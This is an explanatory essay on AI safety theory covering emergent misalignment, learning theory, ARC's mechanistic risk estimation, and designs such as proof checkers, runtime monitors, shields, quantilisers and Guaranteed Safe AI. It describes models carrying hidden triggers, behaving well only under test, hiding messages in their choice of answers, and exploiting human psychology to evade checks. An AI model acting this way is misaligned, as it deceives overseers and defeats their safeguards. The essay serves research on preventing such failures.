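Kosoy's argument relies on alignment being a small target, but some of the same experiments give a reason to doubt that it is. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. Just 200 examples completely suppressed the misalignment on their tests, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. Later work by Soligo and colleagues indicates that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn to behave badly on only one task.

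This suggests that a language model has a compact representation of a bad character and probably also one of a good character. If so, good behaviour may spread as readily as bad. Training that is only roughly right might make the model behave well in general, much as training on insecure code made it behave badly in general. Designers would then not have to specify human values precisely or understand every part of the system.

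The hidden triggers are evidence against the strongest form of this hope. One model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, 50 times as many examples as Wang and colleagues needed. It still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in a programming format. At that rate, a service that received ten million such questions a day would give 41,000 misaligned answers daily. If a model can easily learn broad values, it may also easily learn two sets of them and switch between the two.

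The evidence also comes mostly from question-answering models, whose answers a judge can score in isolation. Kosoy is concerned with agents that make and carry out long plans. Such agents have far more opportunity to pursue a goal that their training happened to reward.

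## What theory can now predict about neural networks

Researchers found the regularities in emergent misalignment by experiment, without a theory of training from which to derive them. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory is beginning to emerge. They call it *learning mechanics*, because it would describe how a network's weights move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move when forces act on them. They offer five lines of evidence:

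- Theorists can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn.
- Very large networks are often easier to describe than small ones, just as a gas with countless molecules obeys a simple law about pressure and volume.
- Simple formulas fit some overall measurements, such as a network's average error.
- Theorists can predict how some training settings should change with the size of the network.
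- Networks with different designs or training data often turn out alike. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

A tiny network shows what an exact solution looks like. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and training should make the product u = ab equal to a target s. If the weights start out equal, the error is squared and each training step is very small, u grows at the rate

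2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. Suppose the data contain two independent patterns, with strengths 1 and 0.1, and both products start at 0.001. The strong pattern gets halfway to its target after about 3.5 units of time, when the weak one is at 2% of its target. The weak one takes about 23 units to get halfway. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved the learning equations for networks with several layers of this kind, and showed that under suitable starting conditions these networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but theorists can describe this tendency precisely only in special cases.

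Large networks are also simpler to analyse, but which simple theory applies can depend on a technical choice, such as how the network's output is scaled. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and others in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its units turn during training to point the same way as the three. When they multiply it by 30, the units hardly move, although the error still falls. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". They understand lazy training much better, and can predict quite accurately how well a lazy network will do on new data. But most tasks require a network to develop new internal features, which lazy networks don't do, so the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

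### From worst cases to averages

Classical learning theory sought upper limits on a network's error that hold whatever weights training finds. In a simplified version, a network's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different functions the network can represent. If d is a million and n is 50,000, this limit is about 4.5, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

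Some networks are large enough to memorise 50,000 photographs with random labels. Such a network also has weight settings that fit the correct labels but do no better than chance on new photographs. A bound that covers every possible setting has to allow for these, even if gradient descent never finds them, so a cleverer proof cannot make this kind of bound useful. Sceptics accuse learning theorists of competing to improve bounds that are useless for any network people care about, and of explaining results only after experimenters have found them.

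Simon and colleagues largely accept the criticism of the old bounds without giving up on theory. They want theorists to predict what typically happens and test the predictions by experiment. This change of aim resembles the move from worst-case to smoothed analysis for the simplex method. They also want to predict coarse statistics, such as the average error over many inputs, without tracking every weight.

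Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent, that experiments are now inexpensive and plentiful, and that most sciences took decades to develop. They concede that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but theories of small parts of the process already help engineers. They think humans working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, though some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. They also think people will need a theory they can follow to oversee these systems.

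The focus on averages is a problem for safety, though. AISI points out that a safety argument about average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states. Coarse statistics may also miss what matters most about a model. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology. They accept that the physics is furthest from the psychology and hope the biology will connect them. Alignment researchers therefore have to check whether each successful prediction concerns anything that could make a system unsafe.

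### Loss and training settings

The best-known predictions concern *loss*, the average error that training tries to reduce. Within a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, more data or more weights. For computing power C, the formula is roughly

loss = A / Cᵏ

where A and k are constants that researchers measure. Such formulas are called *scaling laws*. If k were 0.05, for instance, ten times as much computing would cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Developers can fit the curve to small training runs and use it to decide how to spend the budget for a large one.

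Nobody can yet reliably calculate k in advance from the data and the design of the network. It probably depends on structure in the data, but the design and the training method may also matter. A scaling law is therefore like Kepler's ellipses, which described the planets' orbits before Newton's law of gravity explained them. It predicts well within the range where people have checked it, but without an explanation they have less reason to trust it outside that range.

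Alignment researchers also have more important things to predict than the loss. *You Are What You Eat* compares AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers choose ingredients and conditions to get a particular product. AI engineers can choose theirs to get a particular loss, but they don't know in advance exactly what the resulting system will be able to do. Rare disasters also barely affect a scaling curve, just as they barely raise average regret. AISI lists as an open question whether some measurable sign of concealed goals might follow its own scaling law, which would let developers forecast the model size at which the sign would appear.

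Theory is more successful at explaining the *learning rate* η, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, take a single weight at distance w from the lowest point, and let s be the sharpness of the valley (how steeply it curves). One step of gradient descent changes w to

(1 − ηs) × w

With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight changes sign each time but shrinks toward zero. With s = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the weight still changes sign but grows. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

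In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained several networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using all the training data at every step, and found that the sharpness rose to about this boundary, 2/η, and then stayed close to it. Later theorists explained that training doesn't break down there because, in a real network, the growing jumps also push the weights towards flatter parts of the valley, where the jumps shrink again. Theorists can now predict the path of the weights quite closely in this setting, but they still can't fully explain why the sharpness rises or how it affects what a realistic network learns.

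The most useful results concern moving settings from a small network to a large one. A company cannot afford to train its largest model dozens of times to find the best learning rate. Greg Yang and colleagues therefore write the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where the width is the number of units in a layer, η₀ is a number the engineer tunes, and theory supplies the exponent c. If c is −1, a learning rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096. Theorists looked for the exponents that keep training stable and still let a very wide network learn new features. The resulting set of rules is called the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP.

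Yang and colleagues tested the rules on transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, so a rate tuned on a small network was wrong for a large one. Under μP, the best rate stayed almost the same, so an engineer could tune it on a small network and predict a good rate for a large one before training it. But the theory describes networks in the limit of infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use.

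These rules might help safety researchers indirectly, by letting them change a network's size without accidentally changing how it learns. But a learning rate that works for a small model can also work for a large one even if the two models behave differently.

### When deep reinforcement learning succeeds

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than ordinary training because an agent's actions determine what data it sees next. An environment with two actions per step and 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ possible action sequences. A worst-case theorem must cover environments where only one sequence earns a reward, like the 300-switch lock that gives no clicks. Yet deep reinforcement learning succeeds in many environments with far more sequences, and fails in some that look easier.

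Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested theoretical bounds on 155 environments without randomness, taken from common benchmarks. They listed every state in each environment so that they could calculate the bounds exactly. The existing bounds were poor predictors of where standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms succeeded. A better predictor was whether the best action for an agent that would play at random afterwards, judged by average reward, was also the best action for a perfect player. When it was, the algorithms tended to succeed.

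In some environments, random play is misleading. Suppose going left earns 1 point immediately and ends the game, while going right earns 100 points, but only if the agent then chooses correctly between two actions nine times in a row. After going right, random play has a 1 in 512 chance of making all nine choices correctly, so going right looks worth about 0.2 points and going left looks better. If the agent instead plans its first four moves and plays randomly after that, only six choices are left to chance. The best plan that begins by going right then looks worth 100/64, or about 1.6 points, which is more than the 1 point for going left.

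The *effective horizon* is roughly the number of moves an agent has to look ahead before it can identify the right action by playing randomly from there. The full definition also counts how many random games it takes to compare the actions reliably. Bounds based on this measure matched the performance of two standard algorithms more closely than earlier bounds did. They could also predict the effect of giving an agent extra rewards along the way, or a better starting strategy than random play. Theorists are still looking for a comparable measure for SAT solvers.

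For alignment, the measure could help forecast which tasks an agent will learn to do well, but calculating it exactly requires a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for the real world. It also covers only how easily an agent can find reward. The CoinRun agent that learned to go right found its reward reliably, so correctly predicting its success would not have revealed that it was ignoring the coin.

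### Which solution training finds

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is a more direct attempt to predict whether a network will learn "get the coin" or "go right". It starts from a Bayesian learner that gives a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights. After n examples, each group of similar settings has a *free energy*, approximately

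F = n × loss + λ × log n

The learner gives most of its probability to the group with the lowest free energy. The first term of the free energy measures how badly the group fits the data, and the second measures the group's complexity through a number λ, the *local learning coefficient*.

The coefficient, λ, depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose a single weight differs from its best value by w. If the extra loss is w², λ is ½, and the weight must stay within 0.01 of its best value to keep the extra loss below 0.0001. If the extra loss is w⁴, λ is ¼, and the weight only has to stay within 0.1, so the acceptable range is ten times as wide. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a large share of possible weights produce something close to it.

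For example, a more accurate solution might have a loss that is 0.01 lower than a simple solution's and a λ that is 10 higher.

| Training examples | Advantage of the accurate solution (0.01 × n) | Advantage of the simple solution (10 × log n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Accurate |

The difference between the two advantages is the logarithm of the odds, so a modest difference makes one solution nearly certain. With 1,000 examples, the learner will almost certainly choose the simple solution, even though the accurate one fits the data better. With enough examples it always switches to the accurate solution, because that solution's advantage grows with the number of examples, n, while the simple solution's advantage grows only with log n.

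It never switches if both solutions have the same loss, because the first term then cancels out and every additional example strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. This matches CoinRun, where adding more levels of the same kind did not help. Moving a few coins did help, because "get the coin" then had a lower loss. The match is only suggestive, because the formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

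*You Are What You Eat* applies this reasoning to alignment training. Developers fine-tune models on examples of good behaviour, or reward the answers that people prefer. Both methods change the data or feedback that a model learns from, which changes its internal structure and therefore its behaviour in new situations. Developers control only the first of these steps and understand little of the rest. Even if thousands of pages of specification made aligned behaviour the single best solution, training might settle on a simpler rule that breaks the specification only occasionally. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make this worse, since compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

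But the formula favours whatever is simple, whether or not it is aligned. This could help developers if a broadly good character is simple for a language model to represent, as the quick reversal of emergent misalignment suggests. Whether human values are simple in this sense depends on the network and its data, and nobody has measured it.

The main weakness of the theory is that its theorems describe Bayesian learning, while developers use gradient descent. There is some evidence that the two behave alike. In 2025 Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to spot straight-line relationships in sequences of numbers. The networks first approached a general method, which had a lower estimated λ, and later moved to a memorised solution with a higher one. That is the order in which a Bayesian learner would change its preference as it saw more data. (Here the simple solution was the one that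 worked on new problems, so simplicity and danger need not go together.)

Alignment researchers need to know which solution training will find. Singular learning theory addresses this question but can't yet answer it for a new model. Researchers can estimate λ for a solution they have already found, but to forecast with the formula, they would need to know the competing solutions beforehand. AISI treats it as an open question whether tracking λ during training could predict when a model will become less honest. Critics argue that singular learning theory should predict something important about real networks before anyone declares it better than rival theories.

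*You Are What You Eat* also argues against relying on experiments alone. Engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering, but as they raised the pressure and temperature, people died in accidents, and safe designs came to depend on a theory of heat. The comparison supports looking for a theory, though it doesn't show that one will be ready in time. The paper accepts that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

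### Estimating what one network will do

ARC is trying to predict the behaviour of one particular network from its weights. Suppose a network does something dangerous whenever two of its units are active together, and each is active on 10% of inputs. If the units are independent, both will be active on 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is only a first guess. The weights may reveal that both units take much of their input from the same earlier unit, so that they tend to switch on together. If their correlation is 0.2, the estimate becomes

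0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.028

or 2.8%. (The 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of a unit that is active 10% of the time.) A correlation of −0.1 would lower the estimate to 0.1%.

Random testing can measure an event that happens on 2.8% of inputs without any theory, because 1,000 tests would give a decent estimate. But 1,000 tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million event. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions that each have a one-in-a-million chance, so its overall chance is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests to find it, but someone who understood the structure could measure each condition separately with about three million tests in total.

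ARC wants to use such estimates in training. A separate system would judge whether an output is catastrophic, and developers would adjust the model's weights to reduce the estimated chance of a catastrophic output, even if no test had produced one. A model smarter than the judge may be able to fool it. ARC has other ideas for that problem, but the estimates alone don't solve it.

The estimates must be what ARC calls *mechanistic*, meaning they can never rely on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. For example, suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs but change nothing for the remaining 2¹⁰⁰ or so, so its estimate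 would stay extremely close to 0 until somebody supplied a structural reason for the pattern. This makes sense for a network that might behave well on tests because they are tests, though it looks perverse for an ordinary function.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as good as random testing. If ε is the acceptable error relative to the standard deviation of the network's outputs, random testing needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, or about 10,000 runs when ε is 0.01. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that takes no more time than those runs, up to a constant factor, and has an average squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the outputs.

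The estimator also receives an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the network's list of weights and as hard for a person to read. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over a huge number of questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers.

The argument for the principle is that a surprising pattern must have a cause. Suppose a rough calculation predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the difference is too large to be chance over all its inputs. One possible cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same input, which can be included in the explanation. Another is that only 10 of the 100 input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to list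 those 10 bits, and the estimator can try the combinations. This makes the principle plausible but doesn't prove it, and "mechanistic" does not yet have a formal definition.

The principle is useful only if someone can also find the explanation. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build it during training, using no more time than training does. That would at most roughly double the cost of training, which might be acceptable to a developer trying to stay competitive and avoid a catastrophe.

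### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is an algorithm by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm estimates the average of each output over random inputs that follow a bell curve, for untrained MLPs with random weights.

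If the input to a single ReLU unit follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 1,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.02. Each unit in the next layer adds up the outputs of many earlier units, and this sum also tends to follow a bell curve. The algorithm can therefore calculate the sum's average and variance from the weights and repeat the process layer by layer.

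The sums don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the algorithm also tracks numbers called *cumulants*, which describe how the units vary together and how far they depart from the curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Doubling n divides the error by about 4 when K is 2, and by about 16 when K is 4.

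Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for random sampling. At a width of 256, that would be a 256-fold saving apart from constant factors. The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial of their input. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, which the proof doesn't cover, and checked its answers against about 17 billion random samples. For the same amount of arithmetic at width 256, the best versions had roughly these results:

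| Hidden layers | Error compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep ones. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. Some minor steps take up most of the current program's running time, although Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

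The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer of a network with four hidden layers so that the average output equalled the probability of passing a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. For an event with a probability of about two in a million, that many samples usually contain no cases, and a single case would make the event look about 100 times too common. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% of the true probability. It outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

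They also used the estimates to train a small network to copy another random network, without running any examples through either. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the guarantees hold only for random weights, and the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

### From random networks to trained ones

That limitation matters because deployed networks are trained, and training creates structure that can violate the algorithm's assumptions. In random networks, different units are only weakly related, so the relationships the algorithm leaves out are small. In a trained network, many units may work together to recognise a face or carry out a plan, and a low-order summary might miss the relationships between them.

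Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. The algorithm could handle the random part much as it does now, and an explanation would describe the structured part. In its 2025 post, ARC reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but in 2026 one of its researchers wrote that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use structure that is pointed out to it. He said that good small examples would be a big win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

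The weights alone may also not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal nothing useful. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, are harder to handle because their distribution has no formula, unlike a bell curve. ARC is willing to estimate this distribution from samples, because nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas a model might have been. It would then calculate mechanistically how the model responds to the estimated distribution. For simple distributions this can work better than running the samples through the model, but ARC has spent little time on realistic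 ones.

Of the four kinds of prediction, this one comes closest to what a developer would need to know before using a powerful system, which is the chance that this particular network will do something catastrophic. It is also the furthest from working on the systems that people use. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. Its estimates are also heuristic, because they combine assumptions, such as independence, that nobody has proved for the network in question. ARC responds that whenever such an assumption fails badly, there is a reason that a better explanation could include. But if an estimate were wrong about a dangerous model, its developers would have to find that reason before the model did any harm.

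## Designs in which a failed heuristic costs performance and not safety

Developers who cannot predict what a heuristic will do can still try to build the rest of the system so that the heuristic's mistakes do no harm. Such a design has to meet Kosoy's 2018 condition for admitting a heuristic, which is that it must not break any assumption behind the estimate of risk. If the heuristic then fails, the AI is weaker than its designers hoped but does not become unaligned.

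The greedy packing rule meets this condition if the haulier weighs the van before each trip. A bad packing rule then wastes space, but the scales stop an overloaded van from leaving. This would still be true if the haulier replaced the rule with a neural network that nobody understands. But it works only if the scales are accurate and weight is the only danger, because weighing the van wouldn't reveal that a program had packed fireworks next to petrol.

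### Untrusted search with a trusted checker

SAT solvers already work this way. If a solver's heuristics choose badly, it runs for too long and the user gets no answer. A bug could make it report that a formula has no solution when it has one, but a separate program can check its proof. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to settle a question about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, too much for a person to read, but nobody has to trust the solver because a program can check the proof.

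Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. People need to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system that found it.

The same method works when a large AI model does the searching. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A mathematician can rely on those proofs without knowing how the model found them. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

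A checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but the theorem may not be the one people wanted. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a bank wants software that never lets an account go overdrawn, and a programmer writes this as "balance minus withdrawal is at least 0", using natural numbers. That statement is true for every balance and withdrawal, so Lean will accept a proof of it even for software that pays out £5 from an account containing £3.

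So this design meets Kosoy's condition when people can state exactly what they want, and its safety depends mostly on that statement. Safety also depends on what else the untrusted system can communicate. If 1,024 answers would pass the check, the system's choice among them can carry up to 10 bits of information, which a malicious system might use to send a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a stricter test, which also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit.

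Sometimes people can check a learned method once instead of checking each answer. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example. After a neural network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as ordinary Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Gradient descent found the method, but the guarantee depends only on the code that replaces the network. This approach requires the network's method to be compact enough to extract, which may not be true of a language model that does arithmetic with a large collection of separate rules.

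### Overriding a controller while it runs

A car needs a decision within a fraction of a second and cannot wait for a proof, so control engineers use *runtime assurance*. One common version is the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method for linear programming. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the car, and a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor checks whether the baseline controller could still bring the car to safety after the advanced controller's next action. If it could not, the monitor immediately switches to the baseline controller.

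Suppose the baseline controller just brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. A car moving at speed v then needs a distance of

v² / (2 × 5)

to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Suppose also that the monitor checks every tenth of a second and that the engine can add at most 3 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the neural network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The car travels 2 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and then needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore take over when an obstacle is about 43.2 metres away. As long as the obstacle is further away than that, nothing the network does in the next tenth of a second can make a collision with it unavoidable.

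A bad network makes the car brake too often, which reduces performance. A wrong assumption about the brakes matters far more. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 200 metres to stop. If the monitor still applied them only when the obstacle was 43.2 metres away, the car would hit it at nearly 18 metres per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the monitor to check for signs that the model is wrong, such as a car that slows less than expected when it brakes gently. They also warn that switching the AI off is not always safe. Disabling the controller of a moving car, for example, is unsafe without a backup that can bring the car to a stop. Some systems may have no harmless fallback. A power grid controller that shuts everything down whenever safety is uncertain will protect the turbines but may cut off a hospital's electricity.

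*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, while an unpredictable amount of water flows out. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and make it overflow. If the valve is already open, the shield closes it in time. The agent can explore freely within these limits, and even an untrained agent that acts at random will not make the tank overflow.

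The shield uses the worst-case assumption that no water will flow out, rather than a prediction of the outflow. This makes its model crude but safe, though it sometimes leaves the tank less full than it could be. A shield also needs no information about the agent's goal, so it would block a forbidden action even if the agent had learned the wrong goal. But the agent could still do any harm that the specification doesn't cover.

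Kosoy's own work uses a person as the fallback. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the AI hands control to a human adviser when it is unsure which actions are safe, and learns from what the adviser does. This could also help with a malign hypothesis that predicts correctly until a crucial moment. Its predictions then differ from those of the correct hypothesis, so the AI hands over control, and the adviser's behaviour shows which hypothesis is wrong. Kosoy accepts that the method might fail if the malign hypothesis started with overwhelmingly more weight than the correct one.

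Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, questioned the assumption about the adviser, objecting that a person may act sensibly alone but not after the AI has begun something the person doesn't understand, such as building a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the adviser could keep a diary explaining each step. The AI would have to continue the diary in the same way, so it wouldn't build a reactor without first writing the kind of explanation the adviser would want to see. That would make the adviser a more reliable fallback, but it would limit the AI to plans it can explain to a person.

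### Quantilisers

Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015. It starts from a *base policy*, a fairly safe source of plans, such as a careful person. It ranks the plans by how useful they seem, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the 1% of plans that seem most useful among those the person might have chosen. The design needs neither a fallback nor a list of things to avoid.

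Let b(x) be the probability that the base policy chooses plan x, and c(x) the harm that the plan would cause, which is never below zero. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantiliser divides each of them by q, and it gives every other plan a probability of zero. So no plan's probability can exceed b(x)/q, and therefore

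expected harm ≤ sum over x of [b(x)/q] × c(x) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base policy)

If the base policy's expected harm is 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 10⁻⁴.

This bound does not depend on the ranking, so it would hold even if the ranking came from a neural network that nobody understands or that somebody has sabotaged. Suppose one plan in a billion is a catastrophe that the network mistakenly ranks highest. A system that always chooses the highest-ranked plan would choose the catastrophe every time, but the quantiliser would choose it with probability at most 10⁻⁷. The ranking therefore meets Kosoy's condition. If it is useless, the quantiliser's plans are no more useful than the base policy's, but their expected harm stays within the bound.

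The same arithmetic limits how useful a quantiliser can be, because it can do much better than the base policy only if the bound on expected harm is much weaker. If a careful person has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Reducing q to 10⁻⁶ might make success certain, but it would also raise the limit on expected harm to 1, which could mean certain catastrophe.

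Repeated use can weaken the bound too. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 1%, so the person causes the disaster with a probability of 10⁻⁶. A quantiliser that chooses each action separately, with q = 0.01, might rank the dangerous one highest every time and cause the disaster with certainty. If it chooses among complete three-step plans instead, the probability is at most 10⁻⁴. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* says that choosing too narrowly, or repeating the choice at every step, results in an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like actions because they suit its purposes.

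The safety guarantee depends mostly on the base policy, whose expected harm has to be very low. Nobody can confirm a figure like 10⁻⁶ by watching a few thousand plans. A designer also can't sample from a real person a million times, so in practice the plans would probably come from a network trained to imitate people. The bound would then depend on the network's expected harm, which may be higher than a person's. If the network gives a catastrophic plan a probability of one in 1,000, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose it as often as one time in ten. The safety argument would therefore rely on the network, an unproved heuristic, which Kosoy's condition forbids.

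### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which uses both checkers and fallbacks. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what could happen after each of the AI's outputs. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the outputs meet the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that they do not. The AI itself can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only if they pass the verifier.

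People would still need to understand the world model, which may be easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, for complicated subjects, language models could write parts of the world model as readable programs for human experts to audit.

A world model can be inexact. It can give a set of actions each person might take instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every action in the set. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that the model's claims are all true but leave many details open. The shield's assumption that water might not flow out of the tank is a small example.

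The guarantee is still only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan that provably stays safe for n steps in the model will then stay safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. One remedy is to approve the AI for a limited period and require a new proof before it continues. The runtime monitor can also make short guarantees more useful, since the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps.

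### How much of the world a model has to cover

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody can build good enough models for the dangers that matter most. His main example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the lander's software would not cause a failure. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

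Living things are much harder to model than landers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could approve or reject DNA sequences before a machine makes them. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the limit of what anyone could do.

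*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a whole-body simulation would be necessary only to predict the illness in detail. Checking each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells would be enough to show that the virus cannot infect people. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless in that respect. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, so a cautious model would again reduce performance.

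The reply shows that Dickson asked for more detail than a safety proof needs, but the smaller task is still enormous. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. The check would also miss other routes to harm. Dickson points out that somebody could use gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, bypassing their surface.

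Critics and supporters also disagree about what "guarantee" means. Dickson understood supporters to be offering failure rates of 0% in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a known limit on the risk. Another critic, commenting on the response to critiques, argued that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection does not work against a conditional guarantee, because the proof covers only what happens while the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. The critic also thought that useful overapproximations of this kind were not feasible, and that objection is harder to answer.

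People are the hardest part of the world to model. A commenter on the same response asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model allows for every possible human reaction, almost any message could lead to disaster, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every message. If it allows for fewer reactions, a persuasive AI may find one that the modellers left out. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the method does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It recommends using the method on electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. The approach might therefore make those systems safer without making a general assistant safe.

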